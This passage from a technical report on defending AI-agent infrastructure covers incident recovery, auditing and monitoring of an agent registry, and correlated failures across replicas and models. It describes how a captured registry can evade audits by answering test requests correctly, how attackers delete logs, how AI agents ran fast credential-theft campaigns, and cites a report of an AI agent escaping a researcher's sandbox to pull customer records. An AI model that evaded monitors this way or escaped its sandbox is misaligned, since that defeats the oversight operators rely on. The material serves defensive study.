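Most of the registry's data can't be split this way. Castro and Liskov explain that replicas usually have to read data to work with it, and that protecting it from captured replicas in general was not yet practical when they wrote. Clients can encrypt data the service only has to store, so owners could encrypt their private notes about an agent. But every replica has to read the contact policies to enforce them.

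Splitting is also a poor fit for the model provider's API keys, which attackers have been most eager to steal. The owner of a signing key sends out only signatures, but a model provider expects the API key itself with each request. The company could store that key in shares on four machines, but some machine would still have to assemble it before calling the model. An intruder on the gateway would see the whole key each time an agent used it.

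## Fourth answer: detect, revoke and rebuild

The first three answers limit what an intruder can do but don't remove the intruder. The fourth is to accept that attackers will take over some machines, and to find and recover each one as quickly as possible.

The main argument for this approach is that damage grows with time. The thief who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. At a steady rate that is about $29,000 a day, so an alert at the end of the first day would have prevented about 95% of the loss. A quick rebuild also works against flaws nobody has identified, because it removes whatever the intruder added to the machine, including anything investigators never found.

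Detection can slow a system much less than prevention does. Voting on every decision cut the throughput of SAGA, the agent registry described earlier, to about 1% of normal, but Laws and colleagues found that monitoring kept it at about 95%. Voting also fails once an attacker controls too many replicas. An owner who tests the registry's answers from outside can still notice false ones, no matter how many replicas the attacker controls.

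### The order of recovery

Suppose an intruder has taken over one of the 12 workers in the example, which runs 50 agents. The order of the owner's repairs matters, because some steps are useless if done too early.

1. The owner cuts the worker off from the network. As long as it stays connected, any new key that the owner installs on it goes to the intruder too. The block has to be outside the worker, where the intruder can't undo it.
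2. The owner revokes every credential that the intruder could have read, whether or not a log shows that the intruder read it. Stolen copies still work from other computers after the worker goes offline.
3. If the intruder could have reached a signing key, the owner replaces it and makes every service reject the old one. This has to happen before any machine rejoins, because a thief with the old key could issue credentials to a false worker. It is also disruptive, since honest agents' tokens stop working and all 600 agents need new ones.
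4. The owner copies the worker's disk and logs for investigators, erases the machine and rebuilds it from a trusted image in which the flaw is repaired. Deleting only the known malicious files is risky, because attackers often leave themselves a second way in.
5. The rebuilt worker rejoins the system and receives new credentials.
6. The owner reviews everything the 50 agents did from the start of the intrusion, not just from the first alert. A rebuilt worker does nothing about a changed database record, a false entry in a shared memory store or an instruction that another agent has already followed.

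After a break-in in 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, explained part of this order to its customers. Vercel (2026) told them to replace their secrets before deleting any projects, because deletion alone would not stop a thief from using copied secrets to get into their production systems. It also advised them to search their activity logs and recent deployments for anything unexpected, and to delete any deployment they had doubts about.

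Finding a trusted image can be difficult if the attacker has reached the system that builds the images. In October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days later, according to its incident reports (2026). Since 15 November it has signed releases with short-lived credentials instead of a stored key, so there is no long-lived key to steal. That change would not have stopped the October attack by itself, because the attacker controlled the system authorized to sign releases.

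After an earlier attack in March, LiteLLM checked its last 20 versions by hand, had an outside firm review them and published the versions it had verified, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). A company that does this before an attack can start rebuilding sooner.

### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which an attacker can use what they captured. It has three parts:

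exposure window = time to detect + time to revoke + any validity that revocation cannot end

The last part exists because many services check a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. If the owner detects a theft after 20 minutes and revokes the worker's identity 10 minutes later, a five-minute token issued just before the revocation extends the window to 35 minutes, and a one-hour certificate would extend it to 90 minutes.

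SAGA has a gap of this kind. After an owner revokes an agent in the registry, conversations the agent has already started can continue until their access tokens expire.

The table applies the first two parts to four incidents from 2026. For the leaked key, the clock starts when it became public.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to revoke or remove | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
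| Railway's break-in | 6.5 hours | 19 hours | Stolen customer secrets, until their owners replaced them |
| WorkOS's exposed sales tool | 5 days | Less than a day | Copied records |
| LiteLLM's leaked master key | Short | Not revoked when an attacker used it 136 days later | A GitHub token taken with it |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI | 27 minutes | 77 minutes | Copies that users had already installed |

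The two LiteLLM incidents were part of one attack, which The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reconstructs. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to a system for running agents. The company quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

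On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and nobody had restricted its permissions. The attacker could therefore reach all of the company's code, and used this access 11 days later to publish the malicious release. Early detection did not prevent this because nobody finished the next step.

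A hosting platform may also be unable to revoke the keys it has lost. OpenCode had to tell affected users to revoke their own keys with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (The Hacker News), so each key stayed exposed until its owner read the message and acted on it.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The break-in at Vercel began at another company, Context.ai, which thought it had ended its own intrusion a month earlier.

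In June 2025 Context.ai launched an office suite for consumers, with agents that could act in a user's other accounts. Users granted this access through *OAuth*, a common standard that gives an application a token for an account instead of the password. In March 2026 the company discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), it hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the consumer product.

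Closing Context.ai's servers ended the intruder's access to them, but the intruder had probably already copied some users' OAuth tokens, which still worked with Google. One token belonged to a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions. The attacker used it to take over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted environment variables belonging to some of Vercel's customers, who had no connection to Context.ai.

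Context.ai learned about the stolen tokens in April, partly from information Vercel provided. Neither company has given the date the attacker first used the Vercel employee's token. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) dates that first use to March and the search through customers' variables to March and April. Vercel disclosed the intrusion on 19 April.

A new password would not have helped the employee, because OAuth tokens still work after a password change. Context.ai could probably have prevented much of the later damage by assuming in March that the intruder had copied every token within reach, and revoking them all. It treated the breach as limited to the captured machines, although the tokens gave access to accounts elsewhere.

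OpenAI may have noticed the theft before Vercel warned its customers. One customer reported that OpenAI sent an alert about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure. The customer said the key had never existed anywhere but on Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public account and doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the break-in by then. It still advises security teams to treat such alerts from AI providers as urgent, because the provider may see a stolen key in use before the platform that lost it does.

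The first list of victims was also incomplete. Vercel later widened its search of the logs and found more compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after disclosing it. Such a search depends on logs that may no longer exist. Trend Micro notes that Google keeps the relevant OAuth logs for six months by default on many subscriptions, so if an intrusion went unnoticed for longer, investigators could lose the earliest evidence.

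### Attackers who finish within hours

Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, suspected AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers. He based this on their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but a skilled team with good scripts might also have had both.

Google's investigators have described a clearer case, in which an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written playbooks. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without a human operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. They stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. John Hultquist,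 chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to favour "attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (The Hacker News).

With an alert as slow as Railway's, the campaign Google described would have been over before anybody looked.

Tools for such attacks have also spread quickly. Attackers adopted ARTEX, an AI framework made for testing companies' defences, much faster than they had adopted earlier testing tools, according to Zorz's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that the agent that entered WorkOS's sales tool also ran on ARTEX.

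Fast attacks can be easier to notice. WorkOS missed five days of quieter access and noticed its intruder only when the bulk copying began. Trend Micro warns that alarms tuned to the pace of human attackers may fail against AI, and suggests watching how many different resources one session lists and how quickly it recovers from errors. An attacker can avoid these alarms by slowing down, but that gives defenders more time to find them in other ways.

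If an attack is as fast as the one Sharma and Sedai reconstructed, a program has to cut off the machine and revoke its credentials as soon as an alarm sounds. On the example worker, a false alarm would interrupt 50 agents for as long as a rebuild takes, and many owners would accept that. A false alarm about the token-signing service could stop all 600 agents, and an attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could set it off on purpose.

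Even a justified shutdown disrupts service. The Hacker News' *Chainalysis Breach Exposes All Users' Credentials, Forces Shutdown of Key Services* (2026) describes how Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, had to take services offline in November after an attack by AI agents exposed every user's name, password digest and live tokens. The fewer credentials one machine holds, the less the owner has to shut down to be safe, so the narrow credentials described in the first answer also make the fourth less disruptive.

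### Sixteen attacks on an agent registry

To detect a captured machine by its behaviour, a defender needs to know how the machine should behave. An agent registry suits this method because its rules determine the correct response to every request.

Laws and colleagues divided SAGA's registry into a *protocol manager*, which handles requests, an *access control engine*, which decides whether one agent may contact another, and a database. Of their 16 attacks, seven came from the protocol manager, two from the access control engine and seven from the database. For the database attacks, they put a proxy in front of an uncompromised database and had it alter the messages, which the rest of the registry cannot distinguish from a captured database.

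The attacks fall into six categories. Laws and colleagues also considered how far the operator could undo each kind of damage by restoring the captured part from a trusted image.

| What the captured registry does | Attacks | Example | What a rebuild restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts users out | 2 | Changes a new user's password before storing it | Access, unless the corrupted record occupies the one place that user may have |
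| Admits users without checking their identity | 1 | Skips the outside identity service | Little, until the operator checks every user again |
| Copies private data | 2 | Saves email addresses and passwords for the attacker | Nothing |
| Stops owners from managing their agents | 2 | Applies an owner's new contact policy to a different agent | Control, but contacts made in the meantime have already happened |
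| Allows forbidden contact | 4 | Gives a malicious agent all of another agent's one-time keys | The rules, but not what the other agent has lost |
| Blocks permitted contact | 5 | Deletes an agent's one-time keys | Contact, but perhaps not the work that failed |

Six of the attacks mainly reduce availability, eight violate integrity and two violate confidentiality. The strategy works best against attacks on availability, because a short interruption usually does little harm.

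A malicious agent that has received all of another agent's one-time keys can try to start new sessions without going through the registry, even after the operator has rebuilt the registry. As part of the recovery, the owners of the affected agents would have to replace those keys.

### Auditing from outside, monitoring from inside

Laws and colleagues designed two ways to detect these attacks. One is *auditing*, in which an agent owner tests the registry with requests whose right answers are already known. The owner needs no special access and doesn't have to trust the company that runs the registry.

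Each cycle contains four checks. First, the auditor tries to register a user with invalid credentials, which the registry should reject. Second, it registers an agent, revokes it and tries to reach it, which should fail. Third, it checks that two agents can't communicate when their policies forbid it, and fourth, that two others can when their policies allow it. Any wrong result means that part of the registry is compromised or faulty, although the auditor often can't tell whether the program or the database is at fault.

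In *monitoring*, the cloud operator compares what clients asked for with what the registry did. A program called the *verifier* collects a log of all requests and replies and a log of all changes to the database. It matches the two logs using the unique identifier in each request, and keeps its own copy of what the database should contain.

If the registry confirms that it has revoked an agent at the owner's request, but no matching change appears in the database, the registry has suppressed the request. If a different change appears, something has altered the request. If the database changes without any request, the attacker has inserted the change. The verifier also uses its own copy to work out whether each contact should have been allowed, and compares the result with the registry's decision.

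Legitimate changes take time to reach the database, so the verifier has to wait before raising an alarm. A longer wait means fewer false alarms but gives an attacker more time. Laws and colleagues modelled the delay between data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States and found that waiting 100 milliseconds would eliminate nearly all false alarms.

The verifier can't simply ask a suspect registry for its logs. Laws and colleagues suggest recording the traffic at a trusted proxy before it reaches the registry's program. Alternatively, the registry hands over the keys that encrypt its connections, and the verifier decrypts the traffic itself. If the registry withholds a key or supplies a false one, the traffic stays unreadable, which is itself a sign of compromise. For the database, the verifier can read the files on disk and so bypass the database program. (In their own test,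 Laws and colleagues took the simpler route of querying the database from an approved address.)

### How long a dishonest registry lasts

An auditor can calculate how quickly the checks should expose an attacker. Let *a* be the share of requests on which the registry cheats, and *q* the chance that a check notices when the registry cheats on it. A single check then catches the attacker with probability *aq*. If a cycle has *m* independent checks, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − *aq*)^*m*, so the cycle succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *aq*)^*m*. An event with probability *s* takes 1/*s* attempts on average, and a new cycle starts every *d* seconds. This gives

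expected time to detection = *d* / (1 − (1 − *aq*)^*m*)

Laws and colleagues used four checks every 15 seconds and assumed that a check always notices cheating. If the attacker cheats on 30% of requests, all four checks miss with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. Each round of checks therefore catches the attacker 76% of the time, and detection takes an average of 15/0.76, or about 20 seconds. If the attacker cheats on 1% of requests, the average is about 380 seconds.

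The table extends the calculation. Laws and colleagues did not attack the identity check in their experiment, so only three of the four checks could find anything. One column shows the effect of having only three usable checks. The last column assumes that all four checks work and that the registry answers two requests per second.

| Share of requests on which the attacker cheats | Average time to detection, four checks | Three checks | False answers given by then |
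|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 23 seconds | 12 |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 55 seconds | 9 |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 83 minutes | 8 |

An attacker who cheats ten times less often takes almost ten times as long to detect, so the number of false answers given before detection stays about the same. The main way for an auditor to lower that number is to run more checks, which leaves less capacity for real users.

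These are averages, and near certainty takes longer. An auditor who wants a 99% chance of catching an attacker needs 48 seconds if the attacker cheats on 30% of requests, and 29 minutes if the attacker cheats on 1%. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of going undetected for one minute can cheat on only about 0.7% of requests.

Laws and colleagues tested both methods for a minute against a registry program that gave false answers to 30% of requests. Auditing found about as many false answers as the formula predicts, three or four in a minute. Monitoring found all of them after a brief delay, because it examines every request, not just a sample.

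### The price of voting, monitoring and auditing

Laws and colleagues compared these methods with a registry whose four database replicas vote on every change. Four replicas are enough for the registry to keep working correctly if an attacker controls one of them.

| Defence | Throughput kept | Time for one exchange with the registry | Effect on false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.32 seconds | None |
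| Auditing | About 85% | Under 0.34 seconds | Finds some of them afterwards |
| Monitoring | About 95% | Under 0.34 seconds | Finds them after a brief delay |
| Voting | About 1% | 2.45 seconds | Prevents them |

The throughput figures are for the most common requests, and the times assume that the agents are in Europe and Asia and the registry is in the United States. Auditing appears to add a lot of overhead partly because Laws and colleagues set test requests at a quarter of all traffic. The result for voting depends on the database software they used, BigchainDB. A program designed for the purpose would probably do better.

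Voting cuts the registry's capacity to about 1%, but it slows a single task much less. It adds about 2.1 seconds to an exchange with the registry, while the language models in three test tasks took between 8 and 34 seconds to do their processing. With one exchange per task, arranging a meeting would take about 23% longer and writing a blog post about 6% longer. Agents also don't consult the registry again until their access token expires. The reduced capacity matters more when many agents need the registry at once. If an ordinary registry could handle 6,000 exchanges a minute, one that votes could handle about 60, and the 600 agents in the example would need ten minutes to make one contact each.

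By this comparison, monitoring is the better choice for most companies, provided they can tolerate an occasional false answer before the alarm is raised. A false answer that blocks a contact or rejects a registration usually does little harm in that time, but a single one that permits a contact may be enough for a malicious agent to extract a secret.

### What detection misses

Auditing works only if the attacker can't recognise the auditor. An attacker who controls a registry and can tell which requests are tests can answer those correctly and falsify the rest. Laws and colleagues recommend that auditors use the same software as ordinary clients, connect from similar addresses, vary their timing and copy the habits of real users. Copying those habits is hard because a test may register an agent and immediately revoke it, which few ordinary users do. An auditor could leave more time between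 the steps, but detection would then be slower.

The attacker may not need to recognise the auditor. The formula assumes that the registry gives false answers to users at random, as it did in the experiment. An intruder who wants access to one company's payment agent can give everyone else correct answers, including the auditor, who will then never receive a false one, however many checks it runs. The owners of valuable agents can reduce this risk by running checks from their own accounts, but an attacker could still evade those checks by falsifying only the answers to requests that involve the payment agent.

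Monitoring covers every request, so it can catch an attack on a single agent, but it depends on records that the attacker hasn't tampered with. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM used two jobs to steal engineers' tokens and deleted the jobs' records within minutes, then deleted more records shortly after publishing the malicious release. Owners therefore need to send logs to a separate machine as soon as a program creates them, and to treat any gap as a warning of a possible attack.

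Laws and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the verifier and controls only a minority of the replicas. The verifier accepts whatever a majority of the replicas have recorded, so an attacker who captured a majority could supply a consistent false history of the database. The verifier is also a new target, because it reads decrypted traffic that includes users' passwords. An attacker who broke into it could copy all that traffic and switch off the alarm.

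Neither method detects the copying of data, because a registry that leaks every password can still answer every request correctly. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole users' prompts from three companies that host AI models, and that researchers took months to notice. Users who compared answers would have found nothing wrong. After the discovery, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, stopped using the three companies.

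A defender may notice data theft by watching outbound traffic, or by planting false credentials and waiting for someone to use them. But rebuilding the machines does not undo the theft. The owner can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but cannot do the same for a customer's medical history or a company's source code, which stays exposed indefinitely.

### Voting only for the most sensitive agents

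Laws and colleagues' last design combines the methods by dividing the registry into *shards*, separate registries that each hold the records of some users and agents. A router sends each request to the right shard. The most sensitive agents are registered on shards that use voting, ordinary agents on shards with monitoring or auditing, and agents that could do little harm on shards that protect only against crashes.

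With one voting shard and nine monitored ones, an exchange took 0.63 seconds on average, about twice as long as on an unprotected registry. Exchanges took much longer on the voting shard, where agents still have to wait for the vote. Dividing the registry also limits the damage from a capture, because an intruder on one of ten shards can affect only about a tenth of the records.

In the example, the company might put the 60 agents that make payments or change production systems on the voting shard, and the other 540 on the monitored ones. This works well if the 60 agents seldom need new contacts. If they were also the busiest, the voting shard would soon become a bottleneck, and the company would have to add voting shards or rely on monitoring for some agents that need better protection.

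Every agent also comes to depend on the router. An intruder there could drop requests to any shard, including the one that votes, and read whatever the router decrypts. Clients could detect a false answer if the voting replicas signed their replies and each client checked the signatures itself. The company would also have to decide before an attack which agents are sensitive, and revise the list whenever an agent gained new permissions.

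## Do only some of the machines fall?

Splitting the token-signing key among four machines protects it only if capturing one of them does not also give the attacker a second. The voting registry depends on the same assumption, as does the estimate that an intruder on one worker reaches 50 agents.

There are good reasons to expect attackers to take over machines one at a time. If each machine has its own keys, administrator and network segment, an intruder has to start again at each one, which takes time and gives the owner more chances to notice. Several intruders in 2026 got only part of what they attacked. The intruder in WorkOS's sales tool took only sales and support data, and Railway's attacker got secrets from fewer than 2% of workspaces.

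But companies usually run many identical machines. The 12 workers in the example would normally start from the same image, with the same kernel, packages and settings, so an attack that works on one also works on the other 11, and a program can repeat it within seconds. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011), in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, point out that replicating a service to survive intrusions defeats its own purpose if the replicas share a flaw. A shared credential can also expose many machines at once. At Hugging Face, one connector credential gave access to several clusters.

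### A floor under the risk

A *common-cause failure* is one flaw, key or supplier that brings down several nodes at once. Even a small chance of one matters a great deal. Suppose again that an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each replica independently, and add a 0.5% chance of a single cause that takes all the replicas. If *c* is the chance of the common cause and *P* is the chance that independent captures overwhelm the group, then

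total risk = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *P*

| Replicas | Captures the group can survive | Risk from independent captures alone | Risk with a 0.5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 0.87% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.60% |
| Any larger group | More | Approaches 0 | Never below 0.5% |

With seven replicas, the common cause accounts for more than half of the risk. Adding three more replicas lowers the total risk from 0.87% to 0.60%. Halving the risk from the common cause instead would lower the total to 0.62% without adding machines.

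The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher. If half of each replica's 5% risk came from a common cause, four replicas would have a 2.9% chance of giving false answers. If all of it did, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single replica.

### One flaw in many servers

Using software from different companies does not always prevent shared flaws. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes such a case from 2024 and 2025. Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, software for running AI models, accepted messages over the network without checking who sent them, then unpacked them with a tool that can run code hidden in a message. Oligo then found nearly the same mistake in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, and the open-source model servers vLLM and SGLang.

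Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Meta fixed its version in October 2024, but vLLM and NVIDIA did not fix theirs until May 2025, and Modular until June. Anyone who studied Meta's fix could have spent those months looking for the same mistake in other projects. When Oligo published its account, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project, was still vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated the attack on two of the servers and found thousands of exposed connections of the same general type, but it did not describe any break-ins through this flaw.

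Even more machines can share software lower in the system. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, went unnoticed from 2017 until a researcher found it with an AI tool in 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports. According to Xint's *Copy Fail*, the finder's own page, one short program could use the flaw to take full control of every Linux distribution released since 2017, and the flaw could also help an attacker escape from a container.

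The attacker first needs to run code on the machine. This is hard on a registry replica, which runs only one program, but easy on a worker, where agents run scripts that a model may have been tricked into writing. If the workers in the example used ordinary containers, an attacker who could get a script onto all 12 could have taken over all 600 agents with this flaw alone. MicroVMs would have helped because the attacker would still have had to break out to the host.

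A poisoned package can reach every machine in the same way. An easy defence is to avoid updating all the replicas together. LiteLLM's malicious release was gone from PyPI within about two hours, so an owner who first tried each release on one replica for a day would probably have lost only that replica.

### One control plane

An attacker who takes over an account that controls every replica can compromise them all, even if they run different software. In 2026 attackers stole about $292 million through KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves digital assets between blockchains. The bridge relied on a verifier run by the company LayerZero, which checked each transfer by querying several nodes for a blockchain's records. LayerZero reports that on 6 March an attacker tricked one of its developers, stole the developer's session keys and used them to enter the cloud environment that held the nodes.

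The attacker replaced the software on two nodes. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* explains that these nodes sent false answers only to the verifier and correct answers to everyone else, including LayerZero's monitoring. The attacker then flooded the remaining nodes with traffic until they went offline. This left the verifier relying entirely on the two compromised nodes, and the theft followed on 18 April.

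So the attacker did not need to capture every node. If the verifier had required a quorum of all its nodes, not just those still answering, it would have stopped working instead of approving the theft, unless the two captured nodes were enough for a quorum. OpenZeppelin instead stresses that KelpDAO used one verifier, although LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two independent ones. A second verifier would have helped only if it didn't rely on the same nodes.

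In the example, the four registry replicas could run four different operating systems and still be in one cloud account. Whoever took over that account could replace all four. Castro and Liskov advise using separate administrators, which guards against this.

### Three signers and one screen

Splitting a key among several people doesn't help if all of them rely on the same false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without stealing any signer's key. Bybit's wallet needed signatures from at least three people, who reviewed and approved transfers through a web interface made by another company, Safe. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to a Safe developer the attackers had deceived earlier that month.

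*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers then changed the web interface's code so that it behaved normally for everybody except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the code sent the signer's device a different transaction, one that handed control of the wallet to the attackers. After the signer approved it, the code displayed the original details again, so the next signer probably saw an ordinary transfer too. Finance Magnates reports that investigators found the altered code in browser files on all three signers' computers.

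All three signatures were genuine. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the signers approved the transaction without comparing the screen with the details on their hardware devices. Rivas and colleagues point out that the devices would have shown much of the transaction as unreadable data, and suggest a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules.

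An attacker can also deceive the signers one by one. In April 2026 somebody persuaded two of the five key holders at Drift, another cryptocurrency exchange, to sign harmful transactions in advance, then emptied its vaults of $285 million in under 12 minutes (QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026)).

The four token-signing machines in the example would have Bybit's weakness if they relied on the orchestrator's description of each request instead of checking with the registry replicas directly.

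### Programs written separately

The obvious remedy is to make the replicas different. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the system follows the majority. This works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

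Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

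About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and these shared faults involved students at both universities. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the middle point could come first in the list. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They concluded that the method gives less protection than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

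Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the problem. Many programs drew a circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes different.

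Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and a group failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting therefore removed the effect of one very bad program, but groups whose members shared a mistake still failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the theoretical benefit remains. Across 224 programming problems and 12 models, voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, that figure fell below 30%.

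The two experiments with the missile program used random inputs, so they probably understate the danger from an attacker. Random inputs will rarely trigger a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million, but an attacker who knows about the mistake can send one of those inputs every time.

### Different operating systems

Replicas can also run different existing software, which costs much less than writing new programs. Garcia and colleagues examined 1,887 flaws reported in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2010. When they counted only flaws that could be exploited over a network on servers stripped of unnecessary applications, they found at most one shared flaw for more than half of the 55 possible pairs of systems.

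They also checked whether an owner could have chosen a good combination in advance. Using only the flaws reported up to 2005, they picked four systems that shared few of them: Windows 2003, Solaris, Debian and OpenBSD. From 2006 to 2010, only one reported flaw affected more than one of the four. Four copies of Debian, the best single choice on the earlier data, would have shared nine flaws.

Going from nine flaws to one is a large improvement, but the remaining flaw affected two of the four systems. A registry that can survive only one captured replica fails when two are captured. Some flaws also come from a standard that everyone follows. A weakness in the design of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, affected nine of the 11 systems.

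The choice of systems matters as much as their number. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 shared 81 flaws under the same conditions, because the later system reused much of the earlier one. Running four different Linux distributions would not have protected against Copy Fail, but a replica running OpenBSD would have escaped it because OpenBSD has its own kernel. Garcia and colleagues caution that they counted reported flaws, not break-ins, because nobody publishes good data on how often attackers use each flaw.

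### Models that make the same mistakes

If all 600 agents use one model, a planted instruction that deceives one agent may deceive many others. Using several models should reduce this risk, but models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together gave only 2.3%. An owner who compares models two at a time may therefore underestimate how often all of them fail together. The 5.2% is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems.

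*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and calculated that 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

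*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that shared errors leave a minimum error rate under majority voting, however many models vote. The 0.5% in the table is the same kind of minimum. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from one developer, so better models may not lower the minimum as much as their scores suggest.

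Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups chosen this way with other groups of similar ability. The varied groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests. The largest improvement was 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test where the varied groups also left 5.5 more unanswered. Giving no answer is usually safer than giving a wrong one when an agent is about to restart a production service.

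All of these studies measured errors that no attacker had caused. They don't show how often one planted instruction would work on several models, and an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until it does.

### Automated flaw-finding

Diversity protects a system partly by making attackers repeat their work, and AI makes that work easier. If AI raised the chance of capturing each of four different replicas from 5% to above about 23%, voting among them would be worse than relying on one machine, even if the captures had no common cause.

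Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, as they did with Copy Fail, but getting the repair to the machines took longer than finding and repairing the flaw. The researcher reported it on 23 March 2026, and Linux developers had repaired the kernel's source code by 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. The public announcement came on 29 April, and a working attack was public within a day. Some major distributions had still not sent their users the repair, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*.

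AI also makes variety more affordable. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and that language models have greatly reduced it. A company could have different models write four versions of the registry's policy program, which is small and has exact rules. It could hardly do the same for an operating system. Each new version would also need its own tests and repairs.

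Faster attacks also make updates harder to time. Trying a new release on one of four replicas for a day protects the other three from a poisoned package, but leaves them exposed if the release fixes a flaw that attackers already know. Updating two and then waiting is worse, because either danger would affect two replicas. The owner should test the release briefly on one replica and then update the rest quickly.

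On this evidence, attackers probably gain more for now where machines depend on large, old, widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they learn of it, while owners must wait for the supplier's update and then install it. Defenders have a better chance with small services such as the registry, where AI tools can check all the code and the owner can install a fix the same day.

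### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be records of attacks on groups of replicas that list how many machines fell, how quickly, and why. Public incident reports mostly give the number of victims or stolen keys instead. Researchers would have to follow about 600 similar groups for a year and see no common-cause failures to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is below 0.5%. That is too much data for a single company to collect, though an industry could.

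Very low risks are especially hard to establish. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

Owners could learn something sooner by running the same flaw-finding tools on every variant they use and counting the flaws that affect more than one. They could also let a hired attacker take over one replica and count how many others the attacker controls within a day. The attacker should also be allowed to target administrators' accounts and approval screens, because a count of software flaws would not have revealed the weakness at Bybit.

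## Can the work of AI agents be compared across copies?

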